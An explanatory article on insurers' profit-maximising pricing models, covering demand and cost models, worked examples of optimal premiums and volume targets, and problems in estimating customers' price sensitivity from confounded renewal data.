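# Profit-Maximising Pricing Models: Choosing Actions from Predictions, and How Optimisation Exploits Model Error

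## From predicting an outcome to choosing an action

A profit-maximising pricing model recommends, for each customer, the price with the highest expected profit for the firm. Insurers began building these models around 2000, mainly for car and home insurance. Each model uses statistics to forecast what a customer will cost and how likely that customer is to buy at a given price, then searches the possible prices for the one with the highest forecast profit. Insurers had forecast claims for centuries before anyone added this search, and the usual ways of judging a forecast do not account for the search.

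A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that gives an estimate for a new case, such as the chance that a driver will crash next year or that a subscriber will cancel. When the outcome is one of two categories, analysts often judge the model by its classification error, the share of cases it puts in the wrong category. Accuracy is the remaining share. Anyone can calculate either figure without knowing what the forecast is for.

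Besides a prediction, a decision needs an objective, which is the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximise, such as expected profit over five years. It also needs a lever, which is something the firm controls, such as a price, a discount or a phone call to a customer who may leave. Storms affect an insurer's profit a good deal, but they are not a lever because the insurer can't control them.

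### Why a claims forecast does not give a price

An insurance policy usually runs for a year, and the premium is the price the customer pays for it. A first-time buyer is new business, and a customer who takes another year is a renewal. The retention rate is the share of existing customers who renew. Every premium is based on the risk cost, which is the claims and expenses the insurer expects from that customer over the year.

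Actuaries have traditionally estimated the risk cost. Their US professional body for this kind of business, the Casualty Actuarial Society, stated in 1988 that a "rate" is an estimate of the expected value of future costs. The *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), published by the state regulators' National Association of Insurance Commissioners, starts from that principle but distinguishes the rate from the premium, which also reflects managers' decisions about matters such as marketing and competition. The Financial Conduct Authority's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) similarly found that UK home and motor insurers added a margin to expected claims and expenses, and that only one firm in the sample applied a uniform margin to all its business.

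A claims forecast, however good, covers only the cost part of a price. Suppose an insurer knows for certain that 100 drivers will cost it £400 each on average, and it charges them £440. If it raised the price to £460, it would gain £20 from every driver who stayed and lose the £40 margin on every driver who left, so the increase would raise profit if fewer than a third of them left. The insurer can't tell from its claims records whether ten would leave or fifty.

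The insurer lacks a demand model. *Demand modelling working party* (Tanser, Light and colleagues, 2008), a report by UK actuaries, defines this as a model that predicts how likely a customer is to buy and how that likelihood changes with the price. A customer's price sensitivity is how quickly the likelihood falls as the price rises. *Beyond the Cost Model*, an introduction to the subject for actuaries by Guven and McPhail, illustrates price sensitivity with an accountant who raises the fee for a tax return from $250 to $275. The fee rises by 10%, but revenue rises by only 4.5% if 5 of 100 clients leave, and it falls if 10 leave.

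In a fitted demand model, price sensitivity is the coefficient on price, the number by which the formula multiplies the price. Economists more often use elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when price rises by one percent. The two are easy to confuse, but Guven and McPhail show that elasticity varies with the level of demand even when the coefficient is fixed.

*A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance* (2025) derives a formula for an insurer's expected loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Under the paper's assumptions, the ratio depends on how well the claims model correlates with losses and on the elasticity of demand. So an insurer cannot work out what a better claims model is worth without knowing something about how its customers respond to price. The paper describes elasticity as the hardest of the inputs to obtain.

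### A hundred renewals

A small example shows how far accuracy and profit can diverge. An insurer has 100 customers due to renew, each worth £150 in profit if they do. Without a discount, ten will leave. Six of those ten would stay for a £20 discount, and the other four would leave anyway. The insurer uses a model to predict who will leave, then offers the discount to everyone the model flags. If the model flags a customer who would have renewed at full price, that customer takes the discount and the insurer loses £20.

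| Customers flagged as leaving | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | £13,500 |
| The 4 who will leave regardless | 94% | £13,500 |
| The 6 who would stay for a discount, plus 18 loyal customers | 78% | £13,920 |
| The 6 who would stay for a discount | 96% | £14,280 |
| All 10 leavers | 100% | £14,280 |
| Everybody | 10% | £12,480 |

The first model predicts that everyone renews. It is right nine times in ten but useless, because it never gives the insurer a reason to act. The model in the third row makes more than twice as many mistakes. It misses the four customers who would leave even with a discount and wrongly flags 18 loyal ones, so it is right about 78 people. But 96 customers now renew, bringing in £14,400. Subtracting £480 for the 24 discounts leaves £13,920.

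The reason is that the mistakes cost different amounts. Failing to flag a customer whom a discount would have kept costs £130, the £150 less the £20. Flagging a loyal customer costs £20, and failing to flag a hopeless case costs nothing. Classification error counts each of these as one mistake. With a model that is right only 58% of the time, the insurer could discount as many as 38 loyal customers along with the six and still make more money than by doing nothing. Accuracy still matters, because the third model falls £360 short of the best available result and fewer false alarms would close that gap. Specialists call this shortfall decision loss or regret.

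In marketing research, the four customers in the example are called "lost causes", the six "persuadables" and the ninety "sure things" (*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes*, 2022). A fourth group, "sleeping dogs", leave because the firm contacted them. The usual approach to churn (customers leaving) ranks customers by their probability of leaving, which cannot separate persuadables from lost causes. To separate them, the firm needs the difference between a customer's probability of staying if it makes the offer and the probability if it doesn't.

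The same paper warns that if a retention department measures its success by the share of contacted customers who stay, its best plan is to contact sure things. In the example, a manager with that target could send the discount to 24 loyal customers and report a perfect retention rate, but this would cost the firm £480 and prevent no one from leaving.

Field evidence mostly supports the distinction, though the gains vary with what is measured. Ascarza's *Retention Futility* used field data to argue that firms should choose whom to contact by the expected response to the offer, and that targeting the customers most at risk of leaving might be ineffective (American Marketing Association, 2019). In two field experiments described in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, ranking customers by the profit an intervention would add produced significantly more profitable campaigns than rival models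 did. In *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), a rule that selected 6.47% of a firm's subscribers gave a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than targeting by retention score. Customers with very low scores, whom a conventional campaign would contact first, reacted badly to being contacted.

The 2.35% gain is in the retention rate of the whole customer base, most of whom were staying anyway. The *Prescriptive Canvas* cites research putting the advantage at up to threefold, but that figure measures the effectiveness of the intervention, so the two need not conflict. The insurer in the example also gains only about 3% in total profit.

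### How insurers came to model demand

Insurers thought about how customers would react to prices long before they modelled those reactions. According to the NAIC paper, they used judgement to decide how close they could get to the cost-based premium without driving policyholders away, usually for a broad group such as a whole territory. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that, in theoretical work, Moriconi argued as early as 1982 that rules for setting premiums should take account of market conditions.

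Murphy, Brockman and Lee set out a practical method in *Using Generalized Linear Models to Build Dynamic Pricing Systems* (2000). They described claims modelling as the supply side of the business and customers' response to price as a demand side that deserved equal attention. A generalized linear model is a form of regression that can predict counts and yes-or-no outcomes as well as ordinary quantities. British actuaries already used it to predict claims. Murphy and colleagues used it to predict whether a customer would accept a quote or renew, with the quoted premium, or its ratio to last year's, among the inputs. They found that renewing customers were much less sensitive to price than people asking for a first quote. Combining predicted claims and demand gave the expected profit at each possible premium, so the insurer could choose the premium with the highest expected profit.

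They thought the insurer's real aim was unlikely to be maximising profit over a single year, and that a firm might prefer as much business as possible at a satisfactory profit. Under their scheme, actuaries would be responsible for whether claims matched the cost component of the premium, and the marketing department would be responsible for profit if it set the profit loadings. The paper's conclusion describes the demand models on which those loadings depended as a new area whose predictive power needed more thorough testing.

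Adoption was slow, or at least firms said little about it. When Tanser and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2008, only 11 people finished the questionnaire, nearly half of the respondents had worked on demand models for under a year, and fewer than half of their companies ran regular studies. The working party avoided discussing price optimisation because firms regarded it as commercially sensitive. By 2019 the FCA found that most of the British firms in its sample used models of the probability that a customer would buy or renew. Research has lagged behind practice. In 2026, Günther and colleagues still described cost-based pricing as the dominant approach in actuarial science.

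Price optimisation means setting premiums based on expected profit or volume, using customers' price sensitivity as well as their risk cost. People have disagreed from the start about how to describe it. The NAIC paper gives both the Casualty Actuarial Society's description, in which demand models supplement the cost models, and the Consumer Federation of America's, in which the insurer bases the premium on the most a consumer is willing to pay. The Federation's description oversimplifies the calculation, since an optimiser will also cut the price for a customer who would otherwise leave. But it does capture the fact that two customers with the same risk cost could now receive different prices because a model predicted that they would behave differently.

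### Starting from the objective

The best-known statement of the idea outside insurance is *Designing great data products*, by Howard, Zwemer and Loukides, which O'Reilly published in March 2012. They complained that most products built on predictive models stopped at the prediction, and they proposed a four-step method called the Drivetrain Approach. The designer states the objective, lists the levers, identifies what data would show how the levers affect the objective, and only then builds models.

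Their first example is web search. Google's objective was to show people the most relevant result, and its lever was the order of the results. It found the data it needed in the links between pages, and the model that used them was PageRank. An insurer's objective might be profit from a customer over several years, and its main lever the premium. It would then need data it doesn't have, a record of how customers react when the premium changes. An insurer that starts from its existing data will probably never collect that record, because the data it has is mostly about claims.

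The method also changes which model to build. A bookseller's recommendation engine normally predicts what a customer will like, so it recommends the next volume to someone halfway through a series who would have bought it anyway. Howard and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of purchase with and without the recommendation, then ranking books by the difference, which is the same calculation used to identify persuadables.

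They explain how the Drivetrain Approach works better than they show that it raises profits. Their main example is Optimal Decisions Group, an insurance-pricing firm that Howard founded and that ChoicePoint, a data company, was acquiring in 2008 (Insurance Journal, 2008). The claim that the firm's methods added hundreds of millions of dollars to insurers' profits therefore comes from its founder. Murphy and colleagues' paper had already described the core of the method, which is to combine a cost model and a demand model and search for the best price. The Drivetrain Approach mainly contributed the order of work, in which the model comes last.

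In both versions the firm fits its models first and then picks the action that scores best under them, a procedure now called predict-then-optimise. Different people often do the two jobs. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes a machine-learning team that estimates demand and an optimisation team that uses the estimate to maximise profit. While it works, the optimisation team sees only the profit estimated from the first team's model, not the profit the firm actually earns.

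The example of the hundred renewals hid this difficulty by stating that six customers would stay for a discount. A real insurer would have only a model's estimate of this, and it could never observe the same customer both with and without the offer. Suppose the model is wrong and only two of the six would have stayed. The insurer discounts the same 24 people, expects £13,920 and ends the year with £13,400, which is £100 less than if it had done nothing. Günther and colleagues warn that, in insurance pricing generally, a biased demand model can lead to both worse prices and inflated estimates of what those prices will earn. Predict-then-optimise therefore raises the question of what happens when the quantity a firm maximises is itself a model's output, which forecasting alone does not.

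## How the profit-maximising price is calculated

An insurer combines several models to calculate the profit it maximises. Howard and colleagues describe the parts of one such system, which Optimal Decisions Group, the pricing firm Howard founded, applied to insurance from 1999. The objective was the net present value of the profit from a new customer over several years, which counts later profits for less than early ones. The insurer could add constraints, such as keeping its market share.

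One model gave the probability that a customer would accept each possible price, for new policies and for renewals. Another gave the profit at each price if the customer accepted, which was negative at very low prices because claims and overheads would exceed the premium. Multiplying the two curves gave the expected profit at each price, which rose to a peak and then fell. Retention models extended the forecast to five years by predicting whether the customer would renew each time. A simulator ran these models under many conditions. A manager could ask what would happen if the insurer offered a low price in the first year and raised it in the second, or if a new competitor entered the market. Finally, an optimiser searched the simulated outcomes for the most profitable one.

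Howard's claim that the system added hundreds of millions of dollars to insurers' profits comes with no explanation of how anyone measured the gain.

Guven and McPhail use an invented example to show how the simulator can distinguish plans that look similar in a single period or in policy counts. An insurer wants to cut its car premiums by 5% overall. It can cut every premium by 5%, or cut premiums by 15% for drivers aged 25 to 30 and adjust the rest so that the average cut is still 5%. The two plans earn almost the same profit in the first six months, about $810,000 and $812,000. Two years in, the targeted plan earns $1,076,000 per half-year and the uniform plan earns $889,000, although the number of retained policies differs by only 33.

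### The best price for one customer

For a single customer and a single year, the quantity to maximise is:

expected profit = (price − risk cost) × probability that the customer accepts

Günther and colleagues use the same objective for travel insurance on a price comparison website, where the insurer earns its margin if the customer buys and nothing otherwise. They count expected rather than actual claims, reasoning that good and bad luck average out across a large portfolio.

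Suppose a customer pays £1,000 a year and has a risk cost of £850. She has an 80% chance of renewing at that price, and her price sensitivity is −3. She resembles the average customer in a simulation from *Optimal Illusion* (Miller and Moulder, 2024), a paper on the practical limits of price optimisation. At her current price, the expected profit is 80% of £150, or £120.

Demand models commonly use a logistic curve, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds. An 80% chance of renewing means odds of 4 to 1. With a sensitivity of −3, a price increase of p multiplies those odds by e^(−3p), where e is about 2.718 and p is a fraction, such as 0.1 for 10%. A 10% increase therefore multiplies the odds by 0.74, which lowers them to 2.96 to 1, or a 75% chance of renewing. The curve flattens towards 0% and 100%, so the probability always stays between them.

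| Price change | Price | Chance of renewing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000 | 80% | £120 |
| +10% | £1,100 | 75% | £187 |
| +20% | £1,200 | 69% | £240 |
| +40% | £1,400 | 55% | £301 |
| +49% | £1,490 | 48% | £307 |
| +60% | £1,600 | 40% | £299 |
| +100% | £2,000 | 17% | £191 |

Expected profit peaks at about £307 per customer, with a 49% price increase. More than half of such customers would leave at that price, but each one who stayed would bring in a profit of £640 instead of £150.

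The peak can also be found with calculus. Call the probability of renewing d, and call the price minus the risk cost the margin. Raising the price by £1 brings in an extra £1 if the customer renews, so the expected gain is d pounds. The increase also lowers the probability of renewing by 0.003 × d × (1 − d), and the insurer loses the margin that much more often. At the best price the gain equals the loss:

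d = margin × 0.003 × d × (1 − d)

which simplifies to

margin = £333 ÷ (1 − d)

At £1,000, adding £1 to the price gains 80p and loses about 7p, so raising the price increases profit. At £1,490, the margin is £640 and 1 − d is 0.52, which makes the gain and loss from adding £1 equal.

Ordinary algebra cannot solve this equation for the price, because d depends on the price too. *Efficient Estimation of Structural Models via Sieves* (2022) derives the same condition for a monopolist and solves it with the Lambert W function, which returns the number x for which x times e^x equals a given value. Here that value is 2.31, the odds of renewing at a price £333 above the risk cost. The function returns 0.92, and £333 × 0.92 gives the £307 in the table.

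Economists would reach the same price through elasticity. Ruparelia, Pezzulli and Looft, two consultants and a pricing-software specialist, say in their presentation *Price Optimisation Issues & Challenges* that profit is highest where elasticity equals the price divided by the margin. At £1,000 this customer's elasticity is 0.6 and the ratio of price to margin is 6.7. As the price goes up, her elasticity rises and the ratio falls, until both reach 2.3 at £1,490. The presenters put elasticity well below 1 in many markets, so optimisation will naturally raise prices there. Demand is much more elastic among customers who buy through comparison websites.

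Few insurers would try a 49% increase or have data on how customers react to one. Insurers usually limit how far any price can move. With a limit of 20%, the insurer would charge this customer £1,200 and still make about two-thirds of the possible gain. Profit is also fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at a 40% increase gives up only £6.

### What future renewals are worth

The £307 leaves out profit from later years. If a customer leaves because of this year's increase, the insurer loses that profit too. Suppose it expects to earn £200 from her later renewals if she stays now. Keeping her is then worth this year's margin plus £200. This affects the best price exactly as a £200 fall in her risk cost would, lowering it from £1,490 to £1,393.

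The value of later renewals depends on the price. In a simplified version of their multi-year formula, Ruparelia and colleagues keep the price and the demand curve the same each year and assume that inflation cancels out the interest rate. Expected profit is then margin × d in the first year, margin × d² in the second and so on, because the customer has to renew every time. Over five years, the most profitable increase for the customer in the example is about 27%. The insurer then expects a profit of £269 from her in the first year and £667 in total. If it charged £1,490 every year, it would expect £307 in the first year but only £574 in total. If she could keep renewing indefinitely, the most profitable price would be £1,183.

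Taking a longer view lowers the profit-maximising price more when the margin is higher. Ruparelia and colleagues found that the long-term discount was small for customers whose claims cost 90% of the premium and larger for those whose claims cost 70%. Customers with thin margins bring little future profit, so the insurer gains less from offering a discount to keep them.

Emms, Haberman and Savoulli (2006), in *Optimal Strategies for Pricing General Insurance*, found a similar effect for an insurer that competes for new customers. In their model, the insurer charges a fixed fraction of the average market premium, and its volume grows faster the further it undercuts the market. If market prices are steady and above break-even, the best premium is roughly the break-even premium plus 1/(aT) of the market average, where T is the number of years and a measures how strongly volume responds to price.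 Using their value of 2.55 for a, with a market average of £1,000 and a break-even premium of £850, the best premium is about £889 over ten years and £870 over twenty. These low prices depend on some generous assumptions, including that at £889 the insurer's volume could grow about seventeenfold in ten years without any competitor responding.

Multi-year optimisation requires forecasts of claims, demand and market prices for years ahead. Ruparelia and colleagues knew of no property and casualty insurer that set its prices this way. Insurers usually maximised one year's profit while requiring a certain volume of renewals, as a substitute for the customers' future value. For a single customer, the two methods give the same price if the required volume is right, because each renewal rate has only one price on a falling demand curve.

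They tested the substitute on a real European motor portfolio, using projected profits. They first optimised over eight years, then ran a one-year optimisation with the same first-year renewal rate. The one-year version's projected profit was 3% higher in the first year but about 0.3% lower over all eight. It set prices about 3.8% higher for customers with a recent claim, since a single renewal target doesn't show which customers will be worth most later. The result is encouraging, but the test took its renewal target from the eight-year calculation. An insurer using only the one-year optimisation would have to choose the target some other way.

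A longer horizon does not necessarily lower the first year's price either. In a three-year optimisation by Miller and Moulder, the insurer had to meet a volume target only at the end. The best plan raised prices a little more at first and less in later years.

### Sharing a volume target among customers

An insurer with a volume target can't set each customer's price independently, because keeping one customer allows it to lose another. Miller and Moulder measure volume by risk cost. Their optimiser chooses a price change for every customer to maximise total expected profit while holding the risk volume, which is the total expected risk cost of the renewing customers, at a chosen level.

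Suppose the insurer has the £1,000 customer from before and a second customer who is identical except that her price sensitivity is −5. Cutting the first customer's price enough to add £1 of expected risk volume costs the insurer £1.78 in profit. Adding £1 through the second customer costs only £1.00, because she responds more strongly and needs a smaller cut. The insurer can therefore raise the first customer's price until it loses £1 of volume, cut the second customer's price until it regains that £1, and make 78p more profit.

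It can keep making this trade until £1 of volume costs the same from both customers. That happens when the first pays about £1,079 and the second about £945. Their combined expected profit has then risen from £240 to £253, with no change in expected volume. For any customer with a logistic demand curve, the cost of an extra £1 of risk volume is:

(current premium ÷ (s × (1 − d)) − margin) ÷ risk cost

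where s is the price sensitivity without its minus sign, d is the probability of renewing at the new price, and the margin is also at the new price. At the optimum this cost is equal for all customers except those at a price limit. If it differed between two customers whose prices could still move, another trade would raise profit. A customer who has already received the largest permitted increase may still have a higher cost than the others, but the insurer cannot raise her price any further.

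In *Back of the Envelope Price Optimisation*, a presentation to British actuaries, Iwanik and Helm (2013) reduce the rule to buying cheap volume and selling expensive volume. They measure the cost of volume as the profit an insurer gives up by cutting a group's price just enough to gain one policy. In their motor insurance example, this cost is about £71 in an age group with an average premium of £800 and £162 in one with an average premium of £950, so the optimised price falls for the first group and rises for the second. They suggest using the same figure to check the output of complicated pricing software, since it should be nearly the same for every group after a successful optimisation.

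The calculation can also be used to check the target. A fixed volume target affects prices in the same way as a bonus for each renewal. In the two-customer example, the bonus is about £1,160 per customer, on top of this year's margin. On the same demand curve, the first customer's later renewals could be worth at most £769, even if she could renew for ever and the insurer always charged the best price. The limit is lower for the second customer. If the target is meant only to reflect future profit, it is too strict, because the insurer gives up more this year than it can expect to earn back.

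An insurer can repeat the optimisation for a range of volume targets and plot the highest profit at each one. The resulting curve is the efficient frontier. An insurer below the frontier could earn more at its current volume, or keep more volume at its current profit. An insurer on the frontier can increase one only by reducing the other, and the optimisation does not determine which it should prefer. Guven and McPhail draw the curve with the expected loss ratio in place of profit, but the reasoning is the same.

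They also point out that many insurers lose some of the gain from optimisation because they have to publish or file a rating structure, a set of factors such as age and area that determines every premium. An insurer can optimise those factors directly, which is easy to implement but misses any differences between customers that the factors don't capture. Or it can find the best price for each person and then fit a rating structure to the results, which loses part of the gain because the fit is imperfect.

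The same approach works with objectives other than profit. Tamraz and Yang (2017), in *Price Optimisation for New Business*, maximise either total premiums or the number of new customers, with limits on the other quantity and on each price change. Their search method depends on the shape of the demand curve. For a smooth logistic curve, they repeatedly solve a simpler approximation of the problem. They also consider a curve with steps, on which the chance of a sale jumps when the insurer's price passes a competitor's. Methods that follow the slope of the curve fail there, so Tamraz and Yang use a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate sets of prices and recombines the better ones. They assume throughout that competitors keep their prices fixed.

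### The gain in a simulated portfolio

Miller and Moulder tested portfolio optimisation on 100,000 simulated customers, all renewing at the same time. The retention rate averaged 80% and price sensitivity averaged −3, though both varied by customer. Every customer started with a 15% profit margin, and no price could rise or fall by more than 20%. The simulation left out new business, competitors' prices and customers with several policies.

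| | Renewing customers | Average premium | Risk volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price change | 79,578 | $1,004 | $67.98m | $12.00m |
| Same percentage change for everyone | 79,600 | $1,004 | $68.00m | $11.96m |
| Optimised prices | 79,712 | $1,036 | $68.00m | $14.25m |

At a risk volume of $68m, optimisation raised profit from $11.96m to $14.25m, a gain of 19%. Expected claims and expenses were the same in both cases, so the entire $2.29m came from higher premiums. The optimiser raised prices for customers who were unlikely to leave and cut prices for others to replace the lost volume. About a fifth of the customers were at a price limit, far more at the maximum increase than at the maximum cut.

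Customers with a high starting retention rate also tended to receive large price increases, even if their price sensitivity was average. On a logistic curve, a price increase reduces the chance of renewal most for a customer near 50% and very little for one at 95%. Miller and Moulder estimate that about 28% of the gain might come from differences in starting retention. That part of the gain depends on the logistic curve being the right one, and they note that insurers usually choose it with little thought.

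Miller and Moulder found that simply raising every price by 3% would also increase profit by about 19%, but would lose about 2% of the risk volume. The benefit of optimisation over a flat increase in this portfolio is therefore that it keeps that 2%. They conclude that an insurer should spend a reasonable share of its effort on the overall level of its prices. If profit rises after an optimisation, the insurer should check whether average premiums also rose, and whether a flat increase would have done as well.

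Even this gain is a best case for the simulated portfolio, because the optimiser used each customer's true price sensitivity. A real insurer can only estimate this sensitivity, and estimation errors reduce the gain.

### Counting customers or counting risk

Managers might find it more natural to fix the number of customers than the risk volume, because customers are easy to count. In Miller and Moulder's simulation, fixing the number of customers changed the prices completely. The optimiser concentrated price increases on customers with large premiums and cuts on customers with small ones.

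An insurer that must keep a fixed number of customers can raise profit by replacing large policies with small ones, because each customer counts as one whatever the size of the policy. Suppose one policy has a premium of £500 and another £2,000, both with a 15% margin, an 80% chance of renewal and a price sensitivity of −3. Cutting prices to keep one more customer costs £758 in profit on policies like the small one and £3,033 on policies like the large one. The insurer can therefore raise prices on large policies until it loses one customer, cut prices on small policies to keep one more, and gain £2,275. If the constraint fixes risk volume instead, this swap brings no gain, because the profit given up per pound of risk cost retained is £1.78 for both policies.

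Miller and Moulder compared the two constraints at similar customer numbers. Fixing customer numbers gave 14% more profit than fixing risk volume, but 3% less risk volume. Someone who looked only at profit and customer numbers would therefore prefer to fix customer numbers. Miller and Moulder accept that this is legitimate if customer numbers are what the firm cares about, but warn that driving away customers with large policies would shrink its premium income relatively quickly. They prefer to fix risk volume, which treats customers with similar profit margins alike.

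Another option is to fix total premium income, which they expect to give results reasonably close to those from fixing risk volume. But premium income rises with price, so part of a price increase counts towards the target even if no additional customer stays. A constraint to maintain market share, such as Optimal Decisions Group's, involves the same choice of measure, because an insurer can measure its share in customers or in premiums.

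### Results from real motor insurance

Evidence from real portfolios also points to a gain, though the published figures are model estimates. Verschuren (2021), in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets*, studied 71,522 renewal offers that a large Dutch insurer made between 2017 and 2019. Customers let their policies lapse in 29% of cases. Verschuren estimated how they would have responded to other prices and used the results to draw an efficient frontier. By these estimates, the insurer could have made substantially more profit while losing fewer customers.

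Bolancé, Guillen and colleagues (2018) made a more detailed comparison in *Price and Profit Optimization for Financial Services*, published in *Risks*. They used 154,278 car insurance offers that a European insurer made to potential customers in 2012. They estimated demand from 81,854 of these, which came from a random price test, and calculated optimal prices for the other 72,424. Their profit formula also subtracts €11 for each sales attempt. The insurer pays this whether or not the customer buys, so it doesn't affect the best price, but it can mean that an offer isn't worth making.

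They tried two demand models. One assumes that elasticity is the same at every price, and they estimated it at 3.14. The best price is then the expected claims cost multiplied by 3.14 ÷ 2.14, or about 1.47. This rule works only if elasticity is above 1. Otherwise, the model predicts that every price increase adds profit, so no best price exists. The other model is a logistic curve with the price change as one of its inputs, and they found its best price numerically.

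Without price changes, the offers with a positive expected profit had a total expected profit of €84,181. Pricing with the logistic model raised this total to €92,448, and pricing with the constant-elasticity model raised it to €105,425. Across all 72,424 offers, including the unprofitable ones, the average expected profit per offer rose from −€0.23 to €0.11 with the logistic model and €0.29 with the constant-elasticity model.

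Bolancé and colleagues judge the constant-elasticity method better because it produces the higher expected profit. But each method's expected profit is calculated with the same demand model used to choose its prices, so a model that overestimates how much discounts raise sales will also produce a higher expected profit. The constant-elasticity model predicted many more sales after price cuts. For at least one customer, its predicted chance of a sale was 100%, although only about 9% of the offers in the price test succeeded. That test changed prices by no more than 5% in either direction, while the model's recommended changes ranged from a 55% cut to a 47% increase.

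## Measuring how customers respond to price

The best price for a customer depends heavily on her price sensitivity. The £1,000 customer with a sensitivity of −3 had a best price of £1,490 and an expected profit of £307. If the insurer wrongly believed her sensitivity was −1.5, it would charge her about £2,060, and the expected profit would fall to £173. If it believed her sensitivity was −6, it would charge about £1,208, and the expected profit would fall to £244.

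Price sensitivity is hard to measure because the insurer offers each customer only one renewal price. It sees whether she accepts or leaves, but not what she would have done at another price. Guelman and Guillén (2014), in *Actionable predictive learning for insurance profit maximization*, describe the records as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each of five sizes of price change. Each row contains only the customer's response to the change she was offered, and estimating price sensitivity means filling in the four missing responses.

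A model can accurately predict who will renew next year if the insurer keeps setting prices the way it always has. If the insurer plans to set prices differently, it needs to know how the new prices will affect renewals, and records of who renewed at the old prices may be a poor guide to that.

### How past prices mislead

Insurers usually raise premiums most for customers whose expected claims have gone up. But the factors that predict claims, such as age and recent accidents, also affect whether people renew. Statisticians call such factors confounders because they influence both the price and the customer's decision.

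Suppose an insurer has 1,000 settled drivers and 1,000 young ones. With a 5% price increase, 95% of the settled drivers and 80% of the young ones renew. With a 10% increase, the figures are 90% and 75%. The larger increase therefore reduces renewals by five per hundred customers in each group. The table gives the retention rates the insurer would find in its records under three ways of assigning the increases.

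| Who gets the 10% increase | Retention at +5% | Retention at +10% | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 87.5% | 82.5% | −5 points |
| 90% of young drivers, 10% of settled | 93.5% | 76.5% | −17 points |
| 10% of young drivers, 90% of settled | 81.5% | 88.5% | +7 points |

In the second row, the insurer has raised prices mainly for people who were more likely to leave anyway, so its customers look more than three times as sensitive to price as they are. In the third row, it has raised prices for loyal customers, and the larger increase seems to improve retention. An insurer that already optimises its prices is likely to produce data like the third row. Miller and Moulder found that a simple model trained on such data understated price sensitivity.

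The usual remedy is to include the risk factors in the demand model alongside the price change, so that the model compares young drivers with young drivers. In this example that would recover the right answer. Guelman and Guillén say it often fails with real data because some kinds of customer never received some price changes. They describe an insurer that has tried both 5% and 10% increases on drivers under 25 but only 5% on everyone older. A regression will still produce an estimate for older drivers at 10%, by assuming that they react as the younger ones did. The software gives no warning, and with dozens of risk factors the gaps are hard to spot.

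There may also be confounders that the insurer never recorded. For example, the habit of comparing prices every year might both get a customer a cheap deal and make them more likely to leave. Adjusting for age and claims will not remove this confounding.

### Random price tests

In a random price test, an insurer assigns prices to customers at random. *Effective Methods for Measuring and Evaluating the Success of Newly Implemented Pricing* (Guelman, 2015) gives a worked example in which 10,000 policies get a 5% price increase and another 10,000 get a 10% increase. The insurer keeps 92% of the first group and 87% of the second, so the larger increase lowers retention by 5 percentage points.

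The two groups will contain nearly the same mix of young drivers, recent claimants and habitual bargain hunters, and will also be similar in traits the insurer knows nothing about. The 5-point difference therefore estimates the effect of price itself, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The test covers only two increases, so using it to predict the response to a 30% increase requires an assumption about the shape of the demand curve.

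Insurers rarely have such data. As reasons, Miller and Moulder mention the cost of changing the pricing systems, ethical and regulatory worries, and the profit lost by giving customers random prices instead of optimised ones. Guelman adds that firms often don't plan to collect the data. Guelman and Guillén say experiments are more common in marketing than in pricing. This is unsurprising, because customers can reasonably object to being charged more than their neighbours at random, while few would complain about missing a courtesy call.

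The lost profit may be the weakest of these reasons. If the insurer randomly charged half of 10,000 customers like the one above £900 and the other half £1,100, instead of charging them all £1,000, expected profit would fall from £120 per customer to just under £115. The fall is small because the insurer gains back on the higher price most of what it loses on the lower one. The test would cost about £55,000, or 4.5% of the year's profit from those customers, and the insurer could use the results again later to value a new pricing rule. Charging identical customers prices £200 apart is harder to defend than the lost profit.

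### Matching customers who received different increases

Guelman and Guillén had no experimental data, so they tried to approximate an experiment using ordinary renewals. *Customer retention and price elasticity* (Guillén, Pérez Marín and Guelman, 2013) describes the data, which cover 329,000 renewal offers from a major Canadian car insurer between June 2010 and May 2012. The insurer had recorded more than 60 facts about each policy, vehicle and driver. The researchers sorted the price changes into five bands and checked whether each customer had stayed 30 days after the new policy term began.

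Ideally, they would have matched each customer who received a 5% increase with an identical customer who received a 10% increase. Almost no customer has an exact match on all 60 characteristics, so they matched customers on the propensity score, the probability that someone with given characteristics would receive one price change rather than another.

An example shows why one number can stand in for 60. In the second row of the table above, a settled driver had a 10% chance of the larger increase. Suppose the insurer also had retired drivers with the same 10% chance. Then one in ten of each type got the larger increase, so the mix of settled and retired drivers is the same among the people who got it as among those who didn't. Comparing these two groups is fair on average, even if an individual match pairs a settled driver with a retired one. Rosenbaum and Rubin established this property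 in 1983.

The full method has five steps, which Lince (2023), in *Price elasticity in motor insurance*, sets out before applying a version of it to a Portuguese insurer:

1. For each band of price changes, fit a model of the probability of leaving, using only the customers who received a change in that band.
2. For each pair of bands, estimate every customer's propensity score.
3. Match customers who have similar scores but received different price changes. Guelman and Guillén chose the pairs that made the total difference in scores as small as possible.
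4. Fill in the blanks. A customer who had a 5% increase takes her match's estimated probability of leaving at 10%, and the match takes hers at 5%.
5. Fit a final model to all these estimates, observed and filled in, to predict what any customer would do at any of the five price changes.

Guelman and Guillén used the completed table to choose a price change for each customer and to draw an efficient frontier. The insurer's existing prices fell short of that frontier.

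The method requires that the insurer recorded every important confounder and that similar customers received different price changes. Researchers call the second condition overlap. One advantage of matching is that it makes a lack of overlap visible, because a customer with no match at some price keeps a blank in that column. In Guelman and Guillén's illustration, one customer has four of the five columns filled, and another has only the column for her own price change. But the fifth step fills every remaining blank with a prediction, so the final table no longer shows which cells had evidence behind them.

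Those cells are more likely to involve big differences in price. Lince found that propensity scores overlapped more when two bands of price changes were close together. An optimiser that can make large price changes therefore depends on the comparisons with the fewest good matches.

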